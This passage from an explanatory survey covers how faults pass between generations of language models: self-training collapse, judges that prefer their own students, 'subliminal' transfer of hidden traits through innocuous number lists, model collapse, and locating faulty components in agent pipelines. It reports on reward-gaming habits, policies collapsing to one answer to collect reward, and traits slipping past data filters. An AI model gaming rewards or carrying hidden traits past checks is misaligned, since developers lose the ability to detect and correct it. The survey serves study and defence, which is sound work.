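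A wrong label does little harm unless other wrong labels push the model in the same direction. The combined update from B prompts grows in proportion to B if their individual updates point the same way, but only in proportion to √B if their directions are unrelated. With correct labels, the updates for different prompts shared a small component, which began to dominate in batches of about 50 prompts. The errors from majority voting had almost no shared component. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 prompts, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of them.

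Reversing up to 30 per cent of correct marks at random shrank the expected update but didn't change its direction, as with other random verifier errors. When the same share was reversed by a common rule, rejecting the longest correct answers and accepting the shortest wrong ones, the update lost its original direction. Rewarding confident answers also produced worse updates than using correct labels, because it favoured the same kind of answer on every prompt.

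This explanation can account for both the gains and the collapse. At the start, wrong majority answers differ from problem to problem, so their effects mostly cancel. When a policy gives every problem the same answer, the problems share the same error and the effects no longer cancel. Wilson and colleagues also warn that errors can accumulate when training returns to the same prompts. In their own runs, training still favoured correct labels, which raised accuracy on new problems when they took a vote over the model's answers.

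Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid the collapse.

- **Stopping early:** they checked accuracy on 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, for which they had correct answers, and stopped at the peak.
- **Fixing the labels:** they took the majority votes from the original model and never updated them. Training became more stable and performed about as well.
- **Using easier problems:** they kept only the easiest third, where the majority is more often right. The policy did not collapse in three passes through the data.

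The fixed labels succeed even though they contain many mistakes. Their advantage is that the policy cannot change them, so a policy that starts giving the same answer everywhere will lose reward instead of gaining it.

The votes may not account for all of the early gains, because Shafayat and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B for all their experiments, and this model also improved when trained with random rewards.

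### Judges that favour their own students

A model can also influence its successors by writing their training data and then judging the trained models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, then asked GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama to compare the fine-tuned models.

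The leakage score measures how much more often a judge prefers its own student than another judge does. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60 of 100 comparisons, and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in only 40. The two judges' average for that student is 50, and GPT-4o's figure is 20 per cent above it. Gemini's figure for its own student, 60, is also 20 per cent above average, so the pair's score is 20 per cent.

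| Judges | Mistral students (%) | Qwen students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1 | 1.7 |

One student's win is the other's loss, so the score measures how far two judges disagree, but not which of them is biased. A fair judge paired with a biased one would also produce a positive score, and two judges with the same preferences would score zero even if both were biased. Both high-scoring pairs included Gemini, so its preferences may account for much of the effect.

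The bias mostly survived a second round of training. Li and colleagues had a Mistral student write new answers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Mistral on them. The leakage score was 23.6 per cent after one round, and after the second it was 22.3 per cent with new prompts and 19.3 per cent with the old ones. When the judge was a different model from the same family, the score fell to 8.9 per cent for closely related versions and 2.8 per cent for more distant ones.

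The students seem to have picked up a recognisable style. The large models could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to do so correctly identified which of three students had produced an answer 82.4 per cent of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Removing formatting features instead lowered it to 9.8 per cent.

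The leakage was much weaker, at 5.2 per cent, when the large models only chose between answers that the students had written. This is reassuring about a single round of preference training, but Li and colleagues tested only one round, and a small preference can add up if it acts in every generation.

Evaluation is the more immediate problem. If a developer trains a student on one model's answers and then uses the same model to judge it, the developer may mistake a familiar style for quality. The test of Mistral in the Spanish telephone study had this weakness. In tests by Li and colleagues, prompting the judge differently didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3, where zero means no bias.

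### Traits in data that looks unrelated

OpenAI could search its training data for "goblin", but some traits can pass to another model without appearing in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues described the experiment and repeated it with small open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" on 10,000 of the lists and asked it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" A model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. When the student was trained on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, the share rose as high as 50.4 per cent under the model's default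 prompt.

Part of the signal seems to lie in the few digits where teacher and student would predict differently. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which leaving those digits out of training eliminated the effect. A person reading the lists would have no reason to pick out these digits, and a filter for animal words would find nothing.

The effect depended heavily on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's size depends on its "rank". For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The wolf preference was strongest at rank 32 and close to normal at rank 512. The rank that produced the strongest preference differed between animals, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

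Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers did so in only 12.9 per cent without the usual system prompt. Another student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, reached 97.9 per cent with that prompt and 0.9 per cent with Qwen's. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

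The effect is more relevant to practice than the word "artifact" in their title may suggest. Many developers use LoRA, and a deployed model often has the same system prompt it had in training. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models that they fine-tuned through the company's service. Nief and colleagues could not examine those cases because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

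The wolf preference appeared mostly with its prompt, while the goblins spread beyond theirs. The scale of training or the use of reinforcement learning might explain the difference, but no experiment has compared the two cases directly. Nief and colleagues cite 2025 research in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made models misbehave much more broadly. The models rewarded for writing "python" also learned more than the reward required. Developers therefore need to test for a rewarded habit outside the setting where they rewarded it.

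### Model collapse and the loss of rare cases

Training each model on text from the one before can damage later models even if nobody selects among the outputs. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied this process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They use "model collapse" to describe how models first lose rare cases and later produce output that bears little resemblance to the original data.

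Chance alone can cause the first losses of rare words. Suppose 1 in 1,000 sentences in a dataset uses a certain dialect word, and a perfect model of that dataset writes 1,000 new sentences. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the word. If the next model trains only on those sentences, it cannot learn the word, and neither can its successors. If this idealised process kept repeating, a single kind of sentence would eventually replace all the others. The probability that a given kind would be the one left equals its initial share of the data, so the survivor would usually be a common kind.

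Larger samples delay this process, but Shumailov and colleagues identify two other sources of error that more data doesn't remove. A model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may favour some solutions over others.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment that fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles and had each generation rewrite the dataset for the next. Later generations wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. When prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

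In the experiment, the models wrote each new dataset using beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. This selection probably removed rare phrasings faster than random sampling would have.

Keeping a random 10 per cent of the original data in every generation led to only minor degradation. Those models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data. Still, the result points to a weakness in the most alarming predictions, which assume that each generation discards all earlier data.

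In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing training data with adding to it. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, test error rose from generation to generation. When the new stories were added to the original ones and all the earlier generated ones, test error stayed level or fell. The growing dataset also gave later models more to train on, so the researchers ran a control in which entirely synthetic data grew at the same rate. Test error still rose, though more slowly than when the data was replaced.

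Their mathematical analysis explains the difference for a simple linear model. Each generation adds fresh noise to the data. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the i-th generation's noise affects only one part in i of the dataset. It therefore shifts the fitted model by about 1/i as much, and adds about 1/i² as much squared error. The total stays below

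1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The table compares the approximate totals, in multiples of the first model's error.

| Generations | Data replaced | Replaced by a growing synthetic set | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Unlimited | no limit | no limit | 1.64 |

Even a limited error can do harm. In this model, the error can end up 64 per cent higher than at the start. In an experiment with images of faces, the error continued to rise slowly even when the data accumulated, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also cites research in which accumulating synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

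Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. In their regression setting, larger datasets can stop improving the model when as little as 1 per cent of the training data is synthetic. The conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because error can stop falling without growing indefinitely. If synthetic examples are wrong in a consistent direction and make up a fixed share of the data, collecting more data reduces random error but not the bias.

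Researchers have called both outcomes model collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. In one experiment, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

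Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on unrealistic conditions, especially deleting the old data. Schaeffer also worked on the experiments with accumulating data, so the review isn't neutral, but its criticism of those conditions is sound. The group still considers the loss of rare cases a real threat. An average error can hide this loss, just as average accuracy can hide a filter's bias against one dialect. Speakers of minority dialects and people with unusual questions would probably notice the damage first.

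### What later training runs found

Developers rarely train on purely synthetic text, so the effect of mixtures matters more in practice. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures. The synthetic text consisted of web pages that a model had rephrased and textbook chapters that a model had written from a few keywords or an outline.

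With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times as fast as web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Textbooks alone did notably worse than web text. A mixture with two thirds textbooks also did worse, but one with one third textbooks eventually did better.

A likely reason is that a rephrased page keeps much of what its human author wrote, while a textbook written from keywords can contain only what the model has already learned. But the web text in these tests was unfiltered, so the speed-up might be smaller against carefully cleaned text. Kang and colleagues also studied only one round of training. They showed that a model can benefit from another model's text, but did not test what happens when the text it then writes is used to train a third model.

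The experiments with accumulating data also leave out the kind of selection that favoured the goblins. Suppose selection again doubles a trait's odds in every generation, but each new batch of outputs is added to the original data and all the earlier batches. The trait's share of the dataset rises from 1 per cent to about 5.5 per cent after ten generations, compared with 91 per cent if each batch replaces the last. But it keeps rising, and passes a quarter within a hundred generations, because the original data make up a shrinking part of the dataset.

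To keep a trait near its original level, developers would have to keep adding a large enough proportion of fresh human text, or stop selecting for the trait. The first option is becoming harder because text from the web increasingly includes earlier models' outputs. Shumailov and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to track such text at scale. If ChatGPT's answers that mention goblins end up on web pages, a developer who collects those pages as fresh data may be adding the trait back in.

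## Finding the faulty component, and why fixing it can do harm

When a chain of models produces a bad result, the developer has to decide which component to repair. The most direct way to find out is a substitution test, in which the developer replaces one component's output with the correct output, reruns everything after it and records how much the final result improves. Gold-input tests of parsers and speech recognisers work this way.

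### Replacing one output at a time

Suppose a telephone service has three stages. A speech recogniser transcribes the caller's question, a search component finds a passage, and an LLM writes an answer from the transcript and the passage. The service gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, so the developer reruns all 100 with different corrections.

| Corrected output | Wrong answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
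| None | 30 | – |
| Transcript | 20 | 10 |
| Passage | 24 | 6 |
| Transcript and passage | 5 | 25 |

The separate gains add up to only 16, but correcting both outputs gains 25. The difference comes from 9 questions that the recogniser transcribed wrongly and for which the search would have failed even with a correct transcript. Correcting only one output leaves the LLM with either the wrong passage or the wrong question. The last 5 errors come from the LLM, which fails on those questions even when both inputs are correct.

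Testing one component at a time therefore understates the contribution of both. Supplying correct passages fixes 6 answers if the developer does it first, but 15 if the transcripts have already been corrected. Averaged over the two possible orders, the search accounts for 10.5 of the 25 errors and the recogniser for 14.5. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

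The gains from fixing each component separately can also add up to more than the gain from fixing them all. If a writer makes a mistake and a checker misses it, correcting either one repairs the report, so testing each fix separately counts the same case twice. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses Shapley values to divide the blame. In a synthetic run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame and a third step about zero. Shah checked the method only on synthetic systems with known causes. Exact values are also impractical to calculate for long runs, so the method estimates them from a sample of combinations.

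LLMs add a further difficulty, because a second run may succeed without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo. They restore a failed run to the state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action there and let the agent continue five times. For the placebo, they repeat the procedure with the agent's original action.

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

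If the agent succeeds in four out of five runs with the new action and one out of five with the original, the new action is credited with 60 percentage points rather than 80.

All these tests need a system that developers can restore and rerun. For example, *DoVer* (2025), which debugs agents by editing their messages and replaying what follows, requires detailed logs and saved checkpoints. When reruns take a lot of time or computation, predicting where an error would matter most, as REPA does, can help developers choose what to test first.

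### Errors that a step inherits

A wrong step in a long task may be faithful work on a wrong starting point. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, studied this in 68 data analysis tasks with an average of 33 requests each, where later requests depend on earlier results. They count a wrong answer as a cascade error if it meets three conditions:

- The current step makes no new mistake of its own.
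- The step actually uses a wrong result from an earlier step.
- Correcting the earlier result would probably correct the current answer.

If a step correctly ranks markets by a score that an earlier step miscalculated, the wrong ranking is a cascade error. If the right scores were available but the step used an outdated table, the ranking step caused the error itself. It is easy to overlook that an earlier mistake may have nothing to do with a later one.

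Xu and colleagues found that 52 to 69 per cent of failures, depending on the model, were of kinds specific to long tasks, and that cascade errors were the most common of these. An LLM assigned the labels. Human annotators labelled 200 of the failures without seeing its answers and agreed with it on 81.5 per cent. But nobody ran the substitution test described in the third condition, which would have meant correcting the earlier results and rerunning the later steps. The labels therefore depend on an LLM's guess about how that test would have turned out.

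### Asking a model to find the fault

Finding the error in a failed run takes people a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs to identify these steps, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the labels.

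GPT-4o named the responsible agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once, but it found the decisive step most accurately when it read one step at a time.

| Task | Best method (%) | Random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the agent | 53.5 | 20.6 |
| Find the exact step | 14.2 | 11.6 |

The random scores are averages of the paper's figures for its two kinds of system. Compared with them, step-level accuracy looks even worse than the commonly quoted 14 per cent suggests. It fell almost to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

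The diagnoses were more useful when added up across failures. For Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and reads files, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. Individual misjudgments can cancel out in such a count, although a judge that tends to attribute failures to one kind of agent would distort it.

Later scores are much higher. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its tests on Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures. Each was made by inserting one error into a successful run and was kept only if the run then failed, so its cause is well established. But an inserted error may stand out from the text around it, and an ordinary failure often contains several mistakes.

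A method for finding the faulty step can also score highly by using a shortcut. Canale and Soulis cite work by Naagarajan and Streif, who found that always naming the last step as the faulty one was correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time on existing benchmarks. On failures where a replay had confirmed which step was decisive, the same rule did little better than chance.

*ReplayRCA* avoids human labels by giving credit only for repairs that work. Thirteen models each read 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop and proposed one replacement action per run. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points more than a placebo, though the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. For five of the failures, no model proposed a repair that worked. When a strong model had to make its change at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points.

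These are impressive results for a single action, but a repair can work without correcting the original mistake. A later action can sometimes undo the damage or fetch the missing fact. A developer who wants to stop the failure from recurring still has to find out why the agent needed the repair.

### Sorting failures by kind

Developers can also ask what kind of failure occurred. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The groups cover system design, such as agents repeating finished steps; coordination, such as an agent ignoring another's message; and checking, such as approving a wrong result.

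Their dataset has 1,642 runs. Agreement on the labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.88 among human annotators and 0.77 for an LLM annotator. People therefore seem to agree fairly well on what went wrong, even when they would struggle to name the decisive step.

A MAST label can still lead someone to make the wrong repair. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that gave a confident probability because its later stages never checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. The paper classes this as inadequate checking, but a better search for evidence might have helped more than a stricter check.

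A frequent label doesn't necessarily mark harmful behavior either. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents often repeated steps in successful runs as well as failed ones, while incorrect verification was a much better sign of failure. The list of labels also depends on the systems it came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that agents in those systems shared a workspace, and that three MAST labels, including loss of conversation history, have no counterpart among agents that keep private records.

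Cemri and colleagues also made two changes to ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, and report gains of 9.4 and 15.6 per cent. People using their taxonomy can evidently make useful repairs, but the gains don't prove that the diagnosis behind the changes was right.

### How a better component can make the system worse

Correctly identifying the faulty component doesn't guarantee that fixing it will improve the system. Sculley, Holt and colleagues explained why in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), drawing on their experience at Google. A model learns how much weight to give each input in the presence of all the others, so changing one input can make all of those weights wrong. They call this entanglement and summarize it in their best-known principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

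Entanglement can affect even a simple vote. Suppose three models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and no two fail on the same question, so the majority is always right. The developer then replaces the first model with one that gets only 6 wrong, but the second model also fails on all 6. The majority is now wrong on those 6 questions, so the vote's accuracy falls from 100 to 94 per cent, even though the first model's accuracy has risen from 90 to 94 per cent.

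In a chain, a downstream model may have learned to offset an upstream model's bias. Suppose one model scores customer messages for urgency, and every score is 20 points too high. A second model decides which messages go to the front of the queue. It has learned from past cases to use a threshold of 70, which picks out the messages whose correct score is above 50. Out of 1,000 messages, 100 are urgent.

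| Urgency scores | Threshold | Urgent messages missed | Other messages moved forward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points too high | 70 | 10 | 20 | 97.0 |
| Corrected | 70 | 40 | 8 | 95.2 |
| Corrected | 50 | 10 | 20 | 97.0 |

Correcting the scores alone causes the system to miss four times as many urgent messages. Also lowering the second model's threshold restores the old accuracy but doesn't improve on it, because the old threshold had already fully offset the constant bias. If the scores had been too high for only one dialect, a single threshold could not have fully offset the bias, and correcting both models could have improved accuracy.

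The example also shows a weakness of substitution tests. A developer who replaced the biased scores with correct ones and reran the second model unchanged would see accuracy fall by 1.8 points, and might conclude that the original scores were fine. The test needs another run after the second model has been retrained on the corrected scores.

The compensation is sometimes deliberate. A team that needs a slightly different model may train a small second model to correct the first one's outputs, and another team may add a correction to that. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade. It can end in an "improvement deadlock", in which improving any one model makes the whole system less accurate. They recommend teaching the original model to handle the different cases, or doing the extra work of building a separate one.

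Before repairing a component, a developer also has to know who uses its output. If the urgency scores go into a log, another team may be using them to plan staffing, with its own adjustment for the 20 points. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers. Correcting the scores would disrupt the staffing plan, and a developer who didn't know about the plan would have no reason to test it. Access controls can prevent undeclared use. The developer can also keep the old scores available until each user has tested the new ones, though the old scores may become outdated and maintaining both versions costs money.

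*Hidden Technical Debt* contains no experiments that measure how often these problems occur. The mechanisms are credible because they follow from how models learn, but a developer can't use the paper to estimate how likely a particular repair is to do harm.

Xu and colleagues tested a blunter repair for inherited errors. At one point in each task, they cleared all the variables and intermediate results that GPT-5.4 had saved but kept the conversation. The reset slightly raised accuracy on later requests in tasks where accuracy was low or moderate without it, and substantially lowered accuracy where it was high. They conclude that a reset removes bad results from weak runs and useful ones from strong runs.

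This is plausible, but chance could produce much of the same pattern. The tasks were grouped by their accuracy on the same requests later used for the comparison. Unusually bad runs tend to be followed by better ones, and unusually good runs by worse ones, even without a reset. Repeating the runs without the reset would help estimate how much of the pattern comes from chance.

### Replacing the language model in a working system

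The language model is often the component that developers replace most readily. A new model may be more capable but still work poorly with prompts and programs written for the old one.

A model that solves more problems doesn't help if the next program can't read its output. *MASLab* (2025) reports format errors in AgentVerse, a multi-agent system that asks its model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. When the model was Qwen-2.5-14B, these errors accounted for between about a fifth and 57 per cent of incorrect outputs on three benchmarks. *MASLab* examined this case because it was an outlier, so the usual share is probably lower.

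*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that each model it tested in multi-agent systems had its own pattern of failures. When one model replaces another, checks designed around the old model's mistakes may therefore miss the new one's.

A model that does well on one task may do poorly in a related role. Canale and Soulis had five models supervise 87 runs as they happened. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterwards but was the weakest supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, was statistically tied with the best.

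Some drop was predictable, because supervisors didn't know whether a run would fail and could act only at certain points. The change in the models' ranking matters more, because a developer who chose a supervisor for its skill at explaining failures could have picked the worst of the five.

This evidence doesn't show that newer models usually make systems worse, but it does suggest testing a replacement inside the system, on the same inputs as the old model, and looking at individual cases. If the new model fixes 12 of 100 cases and breaks 9, a developer who looks only at the net gain of 3 will miss nine new failures, some of which may matter more than the ones it fixed. Cemri and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same MetaGPT system, another team of agents that writes software. A comparison like this lets developers see how the kinds of failure change as well as the number.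 Adapting the prompts to the new model and testing again would help developers tell whether the model is weak or just a poor fit for the existing prompts.

### Tracing a fault back through training

If a fault entered through training, the equivalent of a substitution test is to replace the suspect reward or examples, retrain, and compare the two models. Retraining can take as much computation as the original training run, so checks that need less are worth doing first.

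One such check compares the rewards for matched outputs with and without a feature, as OpenAI's audit did for "goblin". Ideally, the outputs in each pair differ only in that feature. For example, a developer could take 200 answers with headings, remove only the headings and score both versions. If the versions with headings score 0.3 points higher on average, but readers find the two versions equally good, the reward model rewards headings too much. The readers' judgments are needed because headings might improve the answers, which would justify the higher scores.

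This check can't find a feature that nobody thought to test. Removing a feature may also make the text awkward, and the awkwardness may then lower the score. The change in score after a feature is deleted also only partly predicts what a policy will learn, as the forecasts for edited reward models showed.

Developers can also keep a second scorer out of training and use it only to watch for overoptimisation, as in the experiments with "gold" reward models.

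A second scorer, like an ensemble, can't reveal an error that all the scorers share, so people still need to judge a sample of answers. The second scorer also becomes less independent each time developers use it to make a choice. If they train 20 policies and keep the one it scores highest, they select partly for its mistakes, as best-of-n sampling does.

The third precaution is to record which model produced each training example. Sculley and colleagues recommend labeling predictions with information about the model that made them. For training data, the record could also include the instructions given to the model and the scorer or filter used to select the example. The record would help identify examples from a model with a known trait even when a word search can't detect that trait in them, as with the wolf preference hidden in lists of numbers.

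The records have to cover more than one generation of models. If model A passes a fault to model B, and B writes examples for model C, the records for C's data list only B as the source, so the developer has to consult B's records to find A. The developer also can't trace a fault back through text that has no record of its source, and text from the web usually has none.

Knowing where an example came from doesn't show whether it did any harm. A faulty model may have written 50,000 examples, of which only 200 contain the fault. Removing all 50,000 could leave the next model without useful skills, while removing only the 200 requires the developer to recognise every one. Training small models on each version of the data would help the developer choose, though a small model may not learn the fault that a large one did.
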